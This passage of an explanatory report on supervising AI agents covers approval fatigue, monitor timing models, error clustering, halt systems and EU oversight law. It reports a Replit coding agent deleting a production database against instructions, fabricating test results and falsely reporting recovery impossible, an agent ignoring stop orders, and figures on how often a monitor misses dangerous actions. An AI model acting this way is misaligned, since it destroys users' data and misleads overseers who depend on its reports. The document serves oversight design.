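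Many other agents do less work between human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

### When people approve 93% of requests

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and warns that people stop paying close attention after many prompts.

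A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that supervisors have stopped checking, because a careful supervisor can have the same rate as one who refuses requests at random. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A supervisor who approves 93% refuses 70. A careful supervisor might refuse all 10 dangerous requests and 60 that were merely unhelpful, while one who refused 70 at random would stop, on average, fewer than one of the dangerous requests.

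It does show that people see about 13 acceptable requests for every one they refuse, and dangerous requests are probably much rarer than refusals. Staying vigilant is hard when hazards are rare, as the driving-video tests showed.

A company could measure reviewers' attention directly by inserting harmless test requests that a careful person should refuse. It could also have someone re-examine a random sample of approved requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends similar sampling for automated monitors, with people reviewing some of the cases the monitors did not flag.

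### The Replit database

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on, despite repeated instructions restricting changes. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) also report in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* that the agent had earlier made up data and test results. After the deletion, it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible.

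Their account gives no times, but a single command can delete a database in seconds, as happened at PocketOS. The safeguards would therefore have had very different effects:

| Safeguard | Likely effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| Approve each action | Prevents it if the user understands the command |
| Approve a plan | Prevents it only if the plan mentions the deletion and the agent keeps to the plan |
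| Watch and interrupt | Almost certainly too late |
| Review afterwards | Finds the loss, which the user can repair from a backup |
| Deny access to the production database | The command fails |

The user's instructions worked only as long as the agent followed them. A permission that the agent cannot change would have worked anyway.

A user who believed the false report might have given up on recovering the data, or overwritten the copy that made recovery possible. The operators at Milford Haven had a similar problem when their control system showed a shut valve as open. After a failure, the supervisor needs to check the database itself instead of relying on the agent's description of it.

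The invented data and test results were also a warning. A supervisor who knew about them could have withdrawn the agent's access before the deletion.

### How fast a monitor has to look

Three theoretical papers from 2026 try to calculate when a person or a monitor should check. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider an agent that starts to drift towards a limit, such as a trading agent that takes on more and more debt. Monitoring can work if

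average detection delay + reaction time < escape time

The escape time is the distance to the limit divided by the speed of the drift. The detection delay is

sampling interval × (½ + ln(1/α)/D)

where α sets how few false alarms the monitor may give, and D is how much evidence each look provides. The half is the average wait for the next look.

In the paper's example, the agent starts 2 units from its limit and drifts at 0.1 units per second, so it reaches the limit in 20 seconds. With α = 0.001 and D = 0.2, the monitor takes about 35 sampling intervals to detect the drift. Reaction takes 0.05 seconds.

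| Time between looks | Average detection delay | Before the agent escapes? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 3.5 seconds | Yes |
| 0.5 seconds | 17.5 seconds | Yes, narrowly |
| 1 second | 35 seconds | No |
| 30 seconds | 17.5 minutes | No |

When the agent needs 20 seconds to reach its limit, the monitor has to look at least every 0.57 seconds, rather than every 10, because each look provides only weak evidence. Nagaraj and Lee name their condition after Nyquist, as in the sampling theorem, but the required rate here depends on the evidence in each look as well as on how fast things change. Tolerating more false alarms (α = 0.1) would allow a look every 1.6 seconds.

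A human cannot respond within the reaction time of 0.05 seconds. If a person had to read the alarm and took a minute to act, no checking frequency would be high enough. The condition also needs a generous margin because it uses an average delay. If the total delay exactly equals the escape time, the agent is more likely than not to have crossed the limit already.

The model applies to a steady drift that the monitor can detect, not to a single disastrous command, which Nagaraj and Lee treat separately. If such commands occur at random at a rate Λ, the chance of at least one in time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT), however often anyone checks. At a rate of one per thousand working days, the chance is 22% over 250 working days.

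Their conclusion that only prevention can lower this figure depends on the assumption that no review can intercept an irreversible action. That assumption is reasonable when a person watches the agent and interrupts it, but a system can also hold the command until a person approves it. This check can still fail if the person misunderstands the command, but it happens before the command runs.

### How often to review a workflow

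Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, looks at a slower problem. A company runs a workflow of several AI steps whose quality gradually declines, perhaps because the work changes. The time it can run without human intervention is

autonomy time = (best achievable quality − required quality − allowance for complexity) ÷ rate of decline

and the minimum review frequency for each step is 1 divided by its autonomy time. In one example, a partly reconstructed software workflow can reach a quality of 0.86 and must stay above 0.75, with an allowance of 0.046 for complexity. That leaves 0.064. At a decline of 0.012 per unit of time, somebody has to intervene about every 5.3 units.

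This minimum is too low for safety. It is based on the average time until quality falls below the requirement, and a few unusually long runs pull that average up. With any random variation, quality will already be too low before the review in more than half of cases. The formula also overestimated how long quality would last by about 20% in Azevedo's simulations.

The assumption of a smooth decline is doubtful too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimated that an evaluation of an agent becomes seriously out of date after about 5 weeks, but the 95% interval is 1 to 21 weeks. Much of the change behind one of its measures came in a single step. A fixed schedule can miss a sudden drop for almost the full time between reviews, so it would be sensible to review an agent after every update as well.

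Azevedo is more convincing about what to measure. In the example workflow, one step got 62% of its work right, and corrections raised this to 90%. A supervisor who saw only the corrected work could miss a decline in the step itself, much as the automatic controllers Bainbridge described hid faults by compensating for them. The company should therefore record quality both before and after correction. All the tests used simulated or reconstructed workflows, so the formula is still unproven on real ones.

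### Errors that come in clusters

Both of those models allow for a fixed interval between checks. Yan and colleagues argue that the person should check sooner when there have been recent errors. They use a Hawkes process, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors.

Suppose an agent normally makes one error every two hours, and each error adds 3 per hour to that rate, an addition that fades to 37% of its size every ten minutes. A supervisor wants the chance of another error before the next check to be about 10%:

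| Time since the last error | Errors per hour at that moment | Time until the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Just happened | 3.5 | 1.9 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1.6 | 4.3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 0.65 | 10 minutes |
| Several hours | 0.5 | 12 minutes |

These numbers are invented, but Yan and colleagues tested the basic idea on two sets of records. AgentLogs contains the work of coding agents on real software projects. They found errors in 163 sessions from five projects and tested their predictions on 78 sessions, with 52 errors, that they had not used to fit the model. ODCV-Bench contains 950 runs of agents on tasks with conflicting goals, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. The gains compare a model that knows about earlier errors with one that doesn't, on a logarithmic scale:

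| Prediction | Gain | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| When errors happen (AgentLogs) | 10.0 | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| When they happen and of what type (AgentLogs) | 15.3 | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| Whether a decision fails (ODCV-Bench) | 4.2 per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A gain of 10.0 over 52 errors means that the better model gave the observed timing about 1.2 times the likelihood per error, a modest improvement. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and their intervals don't account for uncertainty about which events should count as errors.

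Clustering also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult part of a task could cause several. Checking sooner after an error makes sense either way. But the cause matters for the paper's further claim, which is an assumption in its model, that checking makes later errors less likely. The researchers tested their rule for handing over control only in simulations.

The model's largest practical problem is its assumption that the supervisor sees errors promptly. In the invented example, someone who learns of an error 20 minutes late has missed most of the dangerous period. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that errors can accumulate during such a delay, which may make steady supervision more valuable. At Replit, the rule would have helped only if the user had realised in time that the test results were made up.

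### Mistakes that reviewers don't see

People often miss an agent's mistakes even when they are looking for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People who read the agent's long record of steps and summaries missed small errors with large effects. In another experiment, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident even though they missed hidden defects. They had run general checks that were not designed to reveal the particular fault.

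A better display can help reviewers catch some errors. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared an ordinary chat record with a diagram of the agent's workflow. In one comparison, nobody with the chat record identified the error, while two of six people with the diagram did. The diagram helped most when the mistake was visible in the structure of the work. It helped little when the agent had treated a fictional place as European, because the reviewer had to question that assumption.

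In the time budget, S was close to zero for these reviewers, but U could be endless, as it was for the crew of Air France 447. Checking twice as often wouldn't help a reviewer who can't recognise the fault.

### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, gives a figure for the last part of the time budget. It describes a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A similar system would have helped the OpenClaw user whose orders to stop had no effect.

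The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem, understand it and decide to stop. Suppose a supervisor checks a job every 10 minutes and needs 5 minutes to understand what is wrong. In the worst case, the job stops 15 minutes 35 seconds after the problem begins. Cutting the halt to one second would shorten that total by less than 4%.

Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what it has already done, and a command it has already sent may keep running. An agent that acts every 5 seconds could take about seven more actions in the 35 seconds after the order to stop.

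OpenAI runs training jobs without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Provided that the monitoring works, the shutdown doesn't have to wait for a person to notice and understand the problem.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, override its output and stop it safely. The article also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It doesn't specify how often people must check a system or how quickly they must be able to intervene.

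Under the 2024 Act, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent would not.

A person's presence alone is weak evidence of compliance. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure the public without showing what the person can see or change. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, suggest judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

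Anthropic opposes rules that would make a person approve every action, because they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but the evidence on attention gives its position some support. Approval may still be useful for the few actions that nobody can undo.

### More review or fewer things to review

Reviewing everything is slow and unpleasant. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

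Reviewing 1,000 agent actions at 15 seconds each would take more than four hours. But only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's study appeared irreversible. At that rate, a supervisor who reviewed only those actions could spend two minutes on each of the 8 and finish in 16 minutes. This is a much better use of attention, though it depends on identifying the right 8. In the study, an AI model classified the actions, and whether an action is reversible can depend on circumstances, such as whether a deleted file has a backup.

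Claude Code's auto mode divides actions in roughly this way. The agent may read files and edit those inside its project without approval, since people can review and reverse the edits. A separate AI model checks riskier actions before they run. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first has flagged:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
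|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The last column is based on only 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the monitor might do worse on those.

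Anthropic recommends auto mode for people who would otherwise turn off approvals altogether, not as a replacement for careful human review of important systems. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide. This is a sensible way to use clusters of blocked actions, and nobody has to watch continuously.

Adding monitors may help less than it seems. Nagaraj and Lee show that monitors with the same blind spot miss the same faults.

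Restricted permissions are the most reliable protection against a known disaster, because they don't depend on anyone noticing the problem. But an agent without access to the production database can't repair it, and somebody has to update the restrictions whenever the agent needs a new tool. Under pressure, people may grant broad access to save time.

Human review is most useful where these measures leave a choice to make, such as whether an unclear request includes deleting old files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends placing human checks where they can still change the outcome, and asking a question the person can answer in one line. An agent can safely wait for that answer if it has not yet acted. One person can then supervise several agents, as remote helpers do with driverless taxis. However, a fault that affects all the agents at once would produce the same kind of queue.
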